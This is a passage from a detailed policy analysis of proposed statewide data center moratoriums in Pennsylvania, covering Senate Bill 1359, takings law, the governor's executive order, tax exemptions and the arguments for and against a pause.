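These thresholds are low. The part of Amazon's Salem Township campus already in operation is more than five times the higher threshold. The bill counts all the facilities at one location together, so a developer couldn't avoid the pause by splitting a campus into small buildings. It also counts the electricity demand of a customer's affiliated companies. Read literally, that could make a small data center "hyperscale" because a large company owns it.

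For 36 months, the bill would freeze:

- construction or expansion of hyperscale data centers
- expansion of smaller data centers that would take them over the threshold
- new power plants and transmission lines required to power a hyperscale data center

Under the bill, state agencies and municipalities could not accept applications or issue approvals, "regardless of when the application was or is received", so a developer who had filed before the law took effect would also have to wait. This part of the bill refers to "a data center", not a hyperscale one, so it could arguably stop small projects too. The title and the rest of the text suggest that the sponsors didn't intend that, and an amendment could easily fix it.

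The attorney general could sue to enforce the moratorium, and any approval that violated it would be void. The bill has no fines and doesn't expressly let residents sue.

It also has no exemptions. It would freeze Homer City and other projects on former industrial sites along with those on farms, and it would apply to hospitals and universities that run large data centers.

**How it compares with the Farm Bureau's request.** The bill's pause is temporary, as the Farm Bureau wants, but hard to call "limited". The Farm Bureau asked for a pause on "large-scale" development, while the bill's 1-megawatt threshold covers data centers much smaller than most people would call large. The Farm Bureau also wants time to study the effects on farmland and rural communities. The bill doesn't order or fund a study, or make the end of the pause depend on new rules, so the three years could pass without a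 study or new rules.

However, the freeze on power lines would address the dispute that occupied the Farm Bureau in the summer of 2026. It would cover the Allenwood line, but perhaps not lines with more than one purpose, such as PPL's Natalie project.

Brown tried to insert the moratorium into Senate Bill 1345 in committee, but the amendment failed 2 to 9. A search found no later vote on Senate Bill 1359, which, like Senate Bill 225, almost certainly expired with the session in November.

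Muth told Grid that the three-year length was chosen partly so other lawmakers could shorten it. A new bill could therefore end up with a shorter pause, perhaps closer to the Farm Bureau's request.

### Would a statewide pause be a taking?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and Pennsylvania's constitution has a similar requirement. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough. Developers, and farmers with contracts to sell to them, could argue that a pause takes the value of their land without compensation.

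The closest precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote new rules. Landowners argued that a complete ban, even a temporary one, was automatically a taking. The US Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3. It held that courts should judge each case on its facts, including the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the nature of the government's action.

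Senate Bill 1359 would last four months longer than the Tahoe pause, but it would restrict land use much less. An owner could still farm the land, sell it to another farmer, or build houses or a warehouse where zoning allows. But the Supreme Court suggested that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The Tahoe agency also used its pause to write a plan, whereas Senate Bill 1359 doesn't require the state to do anything during the pause.

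Suppose a farmer has a $15 million offer from a data center developer and a pause would delay the sale by three years. At 5% interest, the delay would cost the farmer about $2 million, or 14% of the price. Courts have rejected takings claims over much larger losses. The farmer would lose far more if the developer withdrew the offer, but a court would probably not treat a hoped-for sale as property the state had taken.

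A developer can still pressure a local government with a lawsuit. Hill County, Texas, approved a moratorium in May 2026 and withdrew it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A rural county may not be able to risk a judgment of that size even if it expects to win. A state has more money and its own lawyers, which is a practical advantage of a statewide pause.

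### Projects already under way

The strongest legal claims against a pause would come from developers who already have permits and have spent heavily relying on them. Pennsylvania law generally gives a developer five years to complete an approved land development plan under the rules that applied when officials approved it. The legislature could change that law, but a statute that stopped a half-built project would be harder to defend.

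Senate Bill 1359 does not revoke existing permits. But a large campus needs many approvals over several years, so a developer with a township's approval could still be waiting for an air permit. The bill also bars approvals for the "commencement of operation", which could leave a finished building empty. The bill would probably apply to PNK, which still has to submit a land development plan to Gregg Township.

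Lawmakers could reduce the risk of lawsuits by exempting projects that have their main permits or have started construction. Broader exemptions, though, would leave more of the current proposals outside the pause.

### Could the federal government override it?

Congress could pass a law overriding state limits on data centers, but a president can't override a valid state law by executive order alone. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draft federal legislation that would override some state AI laws, but not those on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. He has since criticized New York's pause, so his administration may now oppose state limits more strongly.

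Existing federal law would probably limit a pause only in minor ways. After the Transource ruling, Pennsylvania might not be able to enforce a freeze against an interstate transmission line that PJM had selected. Federal regulation of wholesale power could also complicate the freeze on power plants. But states have traditionally had the power to decide whether a building can go on a particular piece of land.

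Developers could also argue that a pause unfairly burdens interstate commerce. They would probably lose if the law treated Pennsylvania and out-of-state companies alike.

### Could the governor act alone?

A Pennsylvania governor can direct the agencies that answer to the governor, but can't create new law by executive order. In 2015, Governor Tom Wolf used an order to stop new gas leases in state parks and forests. That order applied to state-owned land, but developers usually build data centers on private land.

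Governor Josh Shapiro could try to order the Department of Environmental Protection to delay data center permits. Developers would probably ask a court to force a decision, arguing that state law requires the department to decide on complete applications. Shapiro could not order townships to stop approving projects, because their powers come from the Municipalities Planning Code. He also could not order the Public Utility Commission to stop approving power lines, because it is independent.

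A governor's emergency powers would not help much, because the state constitution has since 2021 limited a disaster emergency to 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

### Statewide pauses elsewhere

Governors imposed both of the statewide pauses that took effect in the summer of 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on July 14 that paused state environmental permits while officials write new standards, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Her order builds on a New York law that requires environmental review of many state and local decisions. Pennsylvania has no equivalent law, so Shapiro would have a weaker legal basis for a similar order.

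New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, according to the North Dakota Legislature's summary of such measures. Lawmakers had shortened it from three years, the Rockefeller Institute reported. Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. She broadly supported the idea but objected that the bill didn't exempt a data center planned for the site of a closed mill, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*.

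| State | Measure | Size covered | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order | 50 megawatts or more | Up to 1 year | Took effect July 14, 2026 |
| New York | Bill | More than 20 megawatts | 1 year | Passed the legislature; unclear whether Hochul signed it |
| Texas | Governor's directive | Data centers seeking a connection to the main state grid | Until an audit is complete | Issued August 3, 2026 |
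| Maine | Bill | 20 megawatts or more | Until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| Pennsylvania | Senate Bill 1359, offered as an amendment | 20 megawatts, or 1 with a small utility | 3 years | Rejected in committee |

Lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions. A moratorium proposed in Oklahoma would have lasted until 2029, and one in Michigan until April 2027. Among the stricter bills, size thresholds ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 50 megawatts in South Dakota. Pennsylvania's bill was therefore near the strict end in both its size threshold and the length of its moratorium.

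Some press reports made the New York and Texas measures sound broader than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that no large data centers could be built in New York for up to a year. But the law firm Linklaters describes New York's order as a pause on state environmental permits, which would not necessarily stop a project that already has them. The order also exempts manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*.

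In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott has required an audit before any data center project "moves forward", according to his office's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas* calls this a "moratorium on new data center development", but Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) concludes that it is not a ban. The directive works through approvals to connect to the grid, so a developer with an independent power supply might be able to keep building. For developers who need the grid, the directive may have much the same effect as a ban. Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warns that it will disrupt projects already under construction.

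Shapiro's August order set new conditions for data center developers but did not pause approvals. Pennsylvania nonetheless sometimes appears alongside these two states, as in *Pennsylvania Becomes the Third State to Crack Down on Data Center Construction* (Bolt, 2026).

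## What are the objections to a pause?

Marcellus Drilling News, a trade publication on the region's natural gas industry, replied to the Farm Bureau on September 25, the day after the paper came out. The publication called the Farm Bureau "one of the good guys" and a usual ally on property rights and regulation, but said it was wrong about the moratorium. The reasons are behind a paywall, and a search found no later reply.

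Other opponents have argued that a pause would cost landowners, construction workers and local governments money, and that developers would build elsewhere. These costs depend largely on how long the pause lasts and whether it stops projects already seeking permits.

### The gas industry and the shale precedent

Gas producers want data centers because power plants burn gas to supply them. The 4.5-gigawatt plant planned at Homer City would burn roughly 0.7 billion cubic feet of gas a day at full output, about 3% of Pennsylvania's production. PennFuture, which supports a moratorium, says an economic plan from Team PA, a business-government partnership, aims to attract data centers with "cheap" gas, faster permits and financial incentives.

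State Senator Gene Yaw, who chairs the Center for Rural Pennsylvania and is a Farm Bureau member, compared data centers to the shale gas boom at the July hearing. He argued, according to Crossley's *A shared community mindset*, that drilling brought jobs, that Pennsylvanians learned the trade and that workers from elsewhere settled in rural towns. Yaw also credited the state's impact fee on gas wells with bringing roughly $3 billion to communities in his district, although the fee has raised close to that amount statewide.

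Pennsylvania has no such fee on data centers. It created the gas fee in 2012, several years after the drilling boom began, so a supporter of a pause could instead cite shale as a reason to set the rules first. Gas companies also have to drill where the gas is, while a data center can often go on former industrial land.

Yaw added that farmers rely on data centers, for example when a tractor uses stored data to control planting and fertilizer. That is a reason to build data centers somewhere, but not necessarily on farms. When Bater warned that once farmland is disrupted, "it doesn't come back", Yaw replied that he did not want data centers on prime farmland either.

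Bater also told the hearing that the Farm Bureau's board had recently adopted a policy supporting a moratorium. The position therefore came from the board, by late July, rather than from a delegate vote.

### The right to sell

A pause would remove the highest bidder for farmland, at least for a while, which could hurt families who are relying on a sale to fund their retirement. The Keystone's *Pa. GOP proposal would block farmers from selling land to data centers* notes that farms can serve as "nest eggs" for families planning to sell to developers. The Cumberland County farmer who turned down $15 million and preserved his land for about $2 million could afford that choice, but an owner with debts or no other savings might not.

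A moratorium would interfere with landowners who want to sell their land for data centers. That objection is awkward for the Farm Bureau, which defends property rights against utilities. At Allenwood, it objected to a line that could cross farms whose owners refused to sell.

Representative Marla Brown argues that protecting the food supply is a responsibility to future generations. A temporary pause would restrict owners less than her proposal, which would keep data centers off farmland altogether. Supporters of a pause can also argue that one owner's sale affects the neighbors, who may face a power line, a weaker well or higher land prices.

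The cost to a seller rises with the length of the delay. At 5% interest, waiting six months for $15 million costs about $360,000, a year costs about $710,000, and three years costs about $2 million. The seller can offset a little of the loss by farming the land or renting it out in the meantime.

Even a short pause could hurt a farmer who already has a contract with a developer. The contract is often an option, which gives the developer the right to buy the land by a certain date but does not oblige the developer to buy. If the option expired during the pause, the developer could back out or offer less. Lawmakers could exempt projects with signed contracts, but that would give developers a reason to sign contracts for farmland before the law took effect.

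### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Construction unions have been among the data center industry's most useful allies. Plautz (2026) reports in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* that union opposition helped defeat data center bills in Pennsylvania and Illinois. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers tells its members that moratoriums "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs".

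Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania State Building and Construction Trades Council, warned that a moratorium could be a way to "make yourself feel good" in the short term but could do harm later (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*). He told Spotlight PA (2026) that communities should ask developers for what they need, such as changes to the plans or money for schools, instead of giving "a blunt 'no'".

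Most data center jobs end when construction does. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction, which lasts 12 to 18 months. It then employs about 50, roughly half of them contractors. At that rate, the five buildings proposed in South Annville would have about 130 permanent workers.

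That is still many more than a farm would employ on the same 100 acres. The state's agriculture department says farming supports nearly 600,000 jobs in Pennsylvania, or about eight for every 100 acres of farmland, and that total appears to include jobs well beyond the farm. However, data center jobs may not go to local people. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks business subsidies, says permanent staff often work in security, maintenance or administration for contractors, which can make the jobs worse (Huangpu and Caruso, 2026, *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa*).

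Construction also provides a lot of work, even though the jobs are temporary. A site that averages 1,000 workers for 15 months provides 1,250 years of work, as much as 50 permanent employees provide in 25 years. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, told Plautz that the construction industry "is about a string of temporary jobs".

A pause on new applications would eliminate few jobs at first, because work could continue on projects already under way. Work would decline later, when those projects finished and no approved ones were ready to start. If developers waited out the pause, most of the work would be postponed rather than lost, though workers who needed jobs in the meantime might have to look elsewhere. A freeze that also covered pending permits would reduce employment much sooner.

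Some of the promised jobs may never exist, even without a pause. Gov. Shapiro has said that some proposals have too little financing, no access to the electricity they need and no agreement with a tech company to use the building, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*.

Maine's experience suggests that unions might accept the study the Farm Bureau wants but not the pause. Unions there supported a bill to study limits on data centers until lawmakers added a temporary ban. In Pennsylvania, Bair supports rules on who pays for grid connections. Union leaders also helped write Shapiro's proposed standards, which require each project to create at least 200 construction jobs, a number a typical data center would easily meet.

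### Local taxes and the comparison with Loudoun County

The Pennsylvania Aggregates and Concrete Association (PACA), whose members would sell materials to data center builders, says data centers can return up to $26 in local tax revenue for every $1. PACA (2026) also argues that moratoriums are redundant because municipalities can already regulate or reject data centers. That overstates municipalities' powers, since Pennsylvania courts expect each municipality's zoning to allow every lawful use somewhere.

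Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, have used the same $26 figure for their own data centers. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group, reports that Loudoun expects nearly $1.3 billion from its tax on data center equipment in the budget year ending June 2027. That is 40% of the county's general fund.

Barron Shaw, the York County orchard owner on the Farm Bureau's July panel, says that Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes computer equipment every year and Pennsylvania does not. Pennsylvania's local governments can tax a data center's land and buildings, but not its servers, which often cost more than the building.

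Suppose a campus has $300 million of land and buildings and $700 million of computer equipment. Loudoun taxes new computers at a little over 4% of about half their cost, and real estate at about 0.8%. The Pennsylvania column is based on an assumed combined county, municipal and school tax of 1.5% of market value.

| Tax in the first year | Loudoun County | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | $2.4 million | $4.5 million |
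| Computer equipment | About $14 million | None |
| **Total** | **About $16 million** | **$4.5 million** |

Shaw's comparison holds up, since the Pennsylvania community would collect a little over a quarter as much as Loudoun would. The gap would narrow as the servers aged and lost taxable value, then widen again when the operator replaced them. But $4.5 million a year is still a lot for a rural school district and township, and far more than a farm would pay on the same land, so they would lose significant revenue if a project went elsewhere.

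Loudoun is also a wealthy suburb of Washington with an unusually large number of data centers. Mecklenburg County, a rural county in southern Virginia where Microsoft has operated data centers for more than a decade, would be a better comparison for most of Pennsylvania. But Mecklenburg can also tax computer equipment, so even its revenue would likely overstate what a Pennsylvania county could expect. The Center for Rural Pennsylvania listed Mecklenburg's county administrator, Alex Gottschalk, as a witness for the July hearing, but a search found no text or report of his testimony.

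A one-year pause would mostly delay this revenue by a year. A community would lose much more if the developer gave up on the site, and a township that had already counted on the money might have to raise taxes or cut spending.

### What the sales tax exemption costs

The state also gives up sales tax on the equipment. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, equipment for a certified data center has been exempt since January 2022. The normal state rate is 6%, so a company that buys $700 million of servers saves $42 million, which is more than nine years of local property tax from the campus in the example. The company saves again each time it replaces the servers.

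The program began in 2016 as a refund, which the state capped at $5 million and later at $7 million. In 2021, the legislature removed the cap and turned the refund into an exemption at the time of purchase. Neither buyers nor sellers have to report the exempt purchases, so the state does not know the program's actual cost.

To qualify for Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption in a county with a large population, a company must eventually invest at least $100 million and create at least 45 jobs. It must also pay at least $1 million a year in wages, according to Gigafact (2026). Split among 45 workers, that is only about $22,000 each. By late October, 16 data center locations held exemption certificates, mostly near Pittsburgh, around Philadelphia and in the northeast, according to *What to know about Pennsylvania's data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026). The state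 names the companies that benefit, including Amazon, but a Revenue Department report does not give each company's savings, according to the Altoona Mirror.

The Shapiro administration estimates that the exemption cost $41 million in 2024–25 and will cost $188 million in 2026–27 and $517 million in 2030–31. These estimates are unreliable. In 2025, the administration expected a cost of only $45 million for 2026–27. Georgia forecast that a similar exemption would cost $327 million in one year, then later raised the figure to about $2.5 billion.

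The estimates also count all of the exempted tax as lost revenue, but the state would have collected it only from data centers that would have come without the exemption. Representative Greg Vitali, who sponsored a repeal bill, thinks they would have come anyway, because data centers "seem to be springing up just fine". The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, says repeal would turn investors away.

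The House voted 197–5 in June to repeal the exemption, and the Senate voted 44–6 for a different bill that would also have ended it, according to City & State PA's *In bipartisan fashion, PA lawmakers vote to repeal tax incentives* (2026). The House and Senate never agreed on one bill. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry had lobbied against repeal, arguing that it would put the state at a "competitive disadvantage" and change the rules after companies had invested, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. state lawmakers found common ground on this data center policy* (2026).

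The state's sales tax exemption weakens the argument that a pause would cost Pennsylvania tax revenue, because the state has already given up the sales tax on the most expensive part of each project. But townships and school districts don't pay for the exemption directly, so a community can gain from a data center even if the state as a whole loses.

### Would developers go elsewhere?

PACA argues that a moratorium would signal that Pennsylvania is "closed for business". Developers have other options, since at least 35 other states offer data centers tax exemptions or other incentives.

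There is some evidence that developers respond to costs. Virginia's audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption would not have come without it. A pause could matter as much to a developer as losing an exemption. If a company had already spent $1 billion on a campus, a year's delay would cost it $50 million at 5% interest, while an exemption would save it $42 million in sales tax on $700 million of equipment. But a developer with only an option on a farm would have much less money tied up. A pause limited to new applications would therefore give developers less reason to leave than one that also stopped half-finished projects.

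Developers may also find it harder to move now than the 2019 estimate suggests. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), more than 100 local governments have banned or restricted data centers. New York has paused state permits for large ones, and Texas is auditing projects that seek a grid connection. According to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, Virginia has added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity use. That would cost a 100-megawatt data center running around the clock about $9.6 million a year.

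In 2022, the utility Dominion Energy temporarily stopped connecting new data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, because it lacked transmission capacity, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The industry stayed, and the county still expects $1.3 billion a year from it. But Loudoun already had a dense network of data centers and fiber-optic cable, so developers had more reason to wait there than they would in a Pennsylvania township with no data centers.

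A serious objection is that a pause could push projects to other states on the same grid. If a project moved to Ohio or Virginia, Pennsylvania farmers could still pay about as much for capacity, while their communities would lose the jobs and property tax revenue. But the project would no longer take Pennsylvania farmland or draw on nearby wells, and it would be less likely to need a new transmission line across the state's farms. Those effects may matter more than the electricity bill to a farmer near a proposed site.

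Both sides have trouble being consistent. People who call the tax exemption wasteful because developers would build in Pennsylvania without it should also doubt that a short pause would drive them out. Business groups that expect a pause to send projects elsewhere should accept that it would also spare Pennsylvania some of the local harm.

### Would a pause slow American AI?

The Washington Examiner opinion article *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future* argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed nationwide moratorium would weaken American innovation and help the country's global competitors. A company that cannot build in Pennsylvania can still try another state, while a national pause would leave it only foreign sites.

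Bater accepts part of the argument. He told the July hearing that data centers were needed for national security but that individual farmers should not bear the burden.

A one-year pause in Pennsylvania would probably have little effect on the national supply of computing. It would not shut down any existing data center, and many of the proposed ones would have to wait for electricity anyway, because developers can build data centers faster than the region can add power plants.

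The objection is stronger if the pause is long or if many states impose one at the same time. Building only a third of PPL's advanced-stage projects would add about 10 gigawatts of data centers, and a three-year freeze could delay much of that. If several other large states did the same, developers would run out of good alternatives, and the combined effect would approach that of a national moratorium.

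### When a short pause becomes a long one

The objections about national competition and a lasting loss of construction work apply mainly to a long or general ban. Even a short pause could drive away a buyer or developer, especially if it covers projects already under way.

A pause can also last longer than intended. In 2008, New York began an environmental review of high-volume hydraulic fracturing, the method that gas companies use in the Marcellus Shale, and issued no permits for it during the review. The review lasted six years and ended in a ban. Landowners who had hoped for gas royalties never received them.

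New York's gas review had no fixed end date. A data center pause that expired automatically after a year would be less likely to continue indefinitely, because the legislature would have to vote again to extend it.

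## What has Pennsylvania done short of a pause, and could a pause pass?

Pennsylvania has put conditions on state permits and tax breaks for large data centers, but those conditions don't keep data centers off farmland. Governor Josh Shapiro set the conditions by executive order on August 18, 2026, five weeks before the Farm Bureau published its paper. Bills that would have gone further almost certainly expired with the legislative session in November. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and several of them won their seats partly by opposing data centers. Even so, a statewide pause probably won't become law in 2027 unless Shapiro changes his position.

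### What the executive order requires

The order relies on the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards, which Shapiro announced in February 2026 and published in full in May. The standards were voluntary at first. Shapiro had asked the legislature to require them for the sales tax exemption on data center equipment, according to *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026). The legislature never passed that change, so Shapiro made it himself in August.

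The May standards in the table come from Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, and the details of the state's 33-page template agreement come from Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026).

| Area | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Energy | Bring enough new generating capacity for the project's full peak demand; pay for the grid upgrades it causes; get 10% of its energy from "clean firm" sources such as nuclear power from 2027, rising to 32% from 2035 |
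| Community | Name the occupant; hold extra public meetings; disclose acreage, power demand and water use; offer local governments an agreement on noise, traffic, lighting and financial contributions |
| Jobs | Invest at least $250 million; create 200 construction jobs, and 50 permanent jobs at 125% of the state's average wage within four years |
| Environment | Meet an efficiency standard; use cleaner backup power; install three public air monitors; write a water plan |

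The energy commitments matter most for farmers' electricity bills, because a data center that supplies its own capacity adds less to PJM's shortage. But data centers in other PJM states don't have to follow Pennsylvania's standards.

A developer who signs the agreement faces penalties for breaking it. The template suggests $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaching the main energy commitments, so a 100-megawatt data center could owe $2.5 million to $10 million a day. But these amounts are negotiable, and terms may differ between developers, according to PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*.

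Some of the other commitments are weak. After the fourth year, for example, a project has to pay its employees at least $1.5 million a year in total, which is only $30,000 each for 50 people.

John Quigley, a former secretary of the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), criticized the standards while they were still voluntary. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation (Or Not) in Pennsylvania*, he objected that developers had to build "solar ready" roofs but didn't have to install panels, and that nobody could enforce a promise of "good faith" talks with a community. He also pointed out that the standards did not cover effects on groundwater and drinking water outside certain sensitive areas.

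The order answers some of this criticism. Developers who sign must now offer a community agreement rather than just discuss one, and DEP can penalize them if they don't. They must also write a water plan, but it is unclear whether the plan would protect a neighboring farm's well.

### Which projects it binds, and what happens to a developer who declines

*Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) covers data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. That includes nearly every commercially significant project in the state, according to *Pennsylvania Data Center Executive Order Adds New Development and Permitting Requirements* (K&L Gates, 2026). The new permit process applies only to applications that DEP received after August 18. Projects keep the state permits and tax exemptions they already had, but any further permits they need go through the new process.

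At the signing, Shapiro said that developers who refused the requirements would have "no pathway" to the approvals they need, according to the Pennsylvania Governor’s Office. The text of the order does leave them a pathway, but a slow one:

- DEP won't start reviewing a permit application until the project has all its local zoning and land development approvals, and any approvals it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater.
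- DEP won't issue any permit until it has reviewed all of the project's applications.
- The project can't use two state programs that promise permit decisions on time.
- The developer can't get the sales tax exemption.

Developers who sign can submit applications one at a time and get each permit when it is ready. They also need local approval before DEP issues any permits.

K&L Gates concludes that the order "can operate like" a moratorium in practice for developers who decline to meet the GRID standards. Meyer reports that the Shapiro administration considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would build a large data center without meeting them. But a company could still do so if it could go without the exemption and tolerate the delay.

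Developers seem to have kept applying since August. The order cited 20 proposed data centers with DEP applications, and DEP's data showed 27 by November 11. The comparison is rough, because *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, put the number at 15 on the same day as the order. It also reported that five projects had every permit needed for their first phase.

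A court could strike down some or all of the order. Shapiro told reporters the order was "without question" within his authority. But a developer could argue that a governor can't add conditions to a tax exemption that the legislature created, especially after the legislature failed to add them. A future governor could also rescind the order.

### What the order does for farmers

Neither the order nor the GRID standards mention farmland. The table compares the order with what the Farm Bureau's witnesses requested in July and with the pause.

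| Farm Bureau request | What the order does |
|---|---|
| Use former industrial sites first and avoid Class I–III soils | Sets no rule on soil or past use; requires local approval |
| Make developers pay for their infrastructure | Requires it of developers who sign; for others, it depends on their utility's terms |
| End special tax incentives | Keeps the sales tax exemption for developers who sign |
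| Track the effects of data centers | Requires annual reports on energy and water, but not on farmland or land prices |
| Improve compensation for land taken by eminent domain | Nothing |
| Pause large-scale development | Nothing |

The order could protect some farmland indirectly. Developers could previously get a state earthmoving permit and break ground before they had zoning approval, according to Meyer. A farm field could lose its topsoil to a project that the township later rejected. The order should prevent this, and it also spares township officials from voting on a site where work has already begun.

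Projects must also be consistent with the local comprehensive plan, which sets out how a community wants to use its land. The Municipalities Planning Code requires counties to plan for preserving prime agricultural land, so DEP could perhaps delay a project that conflicts with such a plan. Whether it could depends largely on how strictly it judges consistency, since many of these plans predate the data center proposals.

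The order adds much less in municipalities without zoning, because a developer could satisfy it with a land development approval that the municipality has little power to deny.

Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Shapiro, defended leaving these decisions to local governments. He said data centers might make sense in parts of the state with "one house every square mile", where no one in the community would be concerned. Some of those places are probably forest, but others are farmland, where the Farm Bureau's members are the people most likely to live.

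The order does not apply to "related non-data center infrastructure", according to Pennsylvania DEP, so it leaves out power lines like PPL's at Allenwood. It does direct DEP to look for ways to remove barriers to better wires on existing rights-of-way. Adding capacity there could reduce the need for new routes across farms, but the order doesn't require utilities to try that first.

The reporting rules are more useful. By July 2027, operating data centers must report how much water they used in each month of the previous year, where the water came from, and their highest use on a single day. The peak-day figure would show short bursts of heavy use. However, PennFuture notes that the order does not specify whether the reports will be public.

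### A ban on good soil: House Bill 2588

House Bill 2588 comes closer than the order to the Farm Bureau's July request on farmland. According to Food Tank, Representative Marla Brown's bill would ban data centers of any size on land where at least half the soil is suitable for farming under the federal soil classes. It would also bar municipalities from allowing hyperscale data centers only on farmland. Without that rule, a township could meet its duty to allow data centers somewhere by confining them to farmland.

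If the 50% test applies to a whole site, a developer could build on 700 acres that included 340 acres of good soil, but not on 40 acres that included 20. A developer whose site failed could buy enough poorer land next door to pass. A limit on the number of good acres a project can use would be harder to avoid.

The bill could also leave some townships with nowhere to put a data center, because nearly all their land is good farmland. Pennsylvania courts normally don't allow that, so the legislature would need to make clear that the ban overrides this rule.

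The bill was still in the House Local Government Committee in August. A permanent ban on data centers on good soil would protect farmland better than a short pause. It would also interfere less with data centers on old industrial land, because it would not stop projects elsewhere. But it would not stop a power line from crossing the protected fields.

### A model ordinance: House Bill 2151

House Bill 2151 would give municipalities a model data center ordinance that they could adopt, change or ignore. Representative Kyle Donahue, a Democrat from Lackawanna County, sponsored it. Representative Jim Prokopiak, a co-sponsor, argued that municipalities are "on their own" when a developer arrives and that most haven't updated their zoning, according to the Bucks County Beacon.

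Food & Water Watch, the Delaware Riverkeeper Network and Green Amendments for the Generations opposed the bill in February. They feared that a statewide model would speed up approvals, especially in rural areas with little money to write their own rules. Maya van Rossum, who leads the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, said communities have different goals and should not get their rules from a pro-industry agency. Ginny Marcille-Kerslake of Food & Water Watch objected that nobody had seen the ordinance the bill would produce. She also wanted developers to set aside money in advance to remove a data center if it is abandoned.

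Other environmental groups supported the bill. The Pennsylvania Environmental Council listed it among four bills to prioritize, because local governments often lack the staff to write an ordinance. By May, the bill assigned the drafting to the Local Government Commission, a legislative agency, according to PA Environment Digest's *Gov. Shapiro Releases Full Governor’s Responsible Infrastructure Development Standards (GRID)* (2026). This assignment seems to address part of van Rossum's objection.

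A model ordinance could help farmers if it kept data centers off good soil and required well studies, as Montour County's ordinance does. But busy township officials might adopt a model unchanged, so one that treated farmland as a convenient site could do harm. The opponents' complaint that they hadn't seen the text is therefore reasonable, even though no municipality would have to use the model.

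By late May, the House had passed House Bill 2151 and the other three bills on the council's list. House Bill 1834 would make data centers pay their own power and grid costs. House Bill 2150 would require annual reports on energy and water use. House Bill 2246 would create a state permit for large water withdrawals by data centers, which could matter most in western Pennsylvania, where no river basin commission issues such permits.

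Shapiro blamed Senate Republican leaders for failing to act on data centers. A search found no report that the Senate passed House Bill 2151 or that House Bill 2588 left committee, so both almost certainly expired on November 30.

### Who else wants a pause

PennFuture (2026) called for a statewide moratorium on March 18, months before the Farm Bureau did. It wants the pause to last until lawmakers adopt policies that:

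- protect natural resources and the constitutional right to clean air and pure water
- keep existing utility customers from subsidizing data centers
- require data centers to secure their power before they connect to the grid
- promote new clean energy

Like PennFuture, the Farm Bureau wants developers to pay their own costs, so the two organizations could support some of the same bills. But the legislature could meet all four of PennFuture's conditions for ending a pause without addressing the Farm Bureau's main concern, the loss of farmland to development.

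Food & Water Watch differs more from the Farm Bureau. In October 2025, it became the first national group to call for a moratorium on AI data centers, and more than 250 organizations, 17 of them from Pennsylvania, have since joined the call. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. lawmakers must pass a full moratorium on hyperscale data centers*, Marcille-Kerslake supports Senate Bill 1359, the three-year moratorium bill. She wants the pause to settle "if — not how" data centers can coexist with what Pennsylvanians need. In its July testimony, the Farm Bureau instead assumed that developers would build data centers somewhere, and asked them to choose better sites and cover their own costs.

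Residents rallied for the three-year moratorium at the Capitol in Harrisburg on June 23. Food & Water Watch says it brought more than 180 people from communities facing data center proposals. Speakers accused Shapiro of siding with technology companies, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium* (2026). Colby Wesner, a pediatrician from Montour County, called the GRID standards a "PR stunt". Two Republican lawmakers attended, including Senator Rosemary Brown, a sponsor of the moratorium bill.

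The Farm Bureau may matter to this coalition mainly because it can reach rural Republicans who would not listen to an environmental group. A similar alliance has formed in Nebraska. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that conservative farmers and the state Sierra Club opposed labor leaders over data centers in Cass County. Officials there approved a 12-month moratorium.

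### Other farm bureaus

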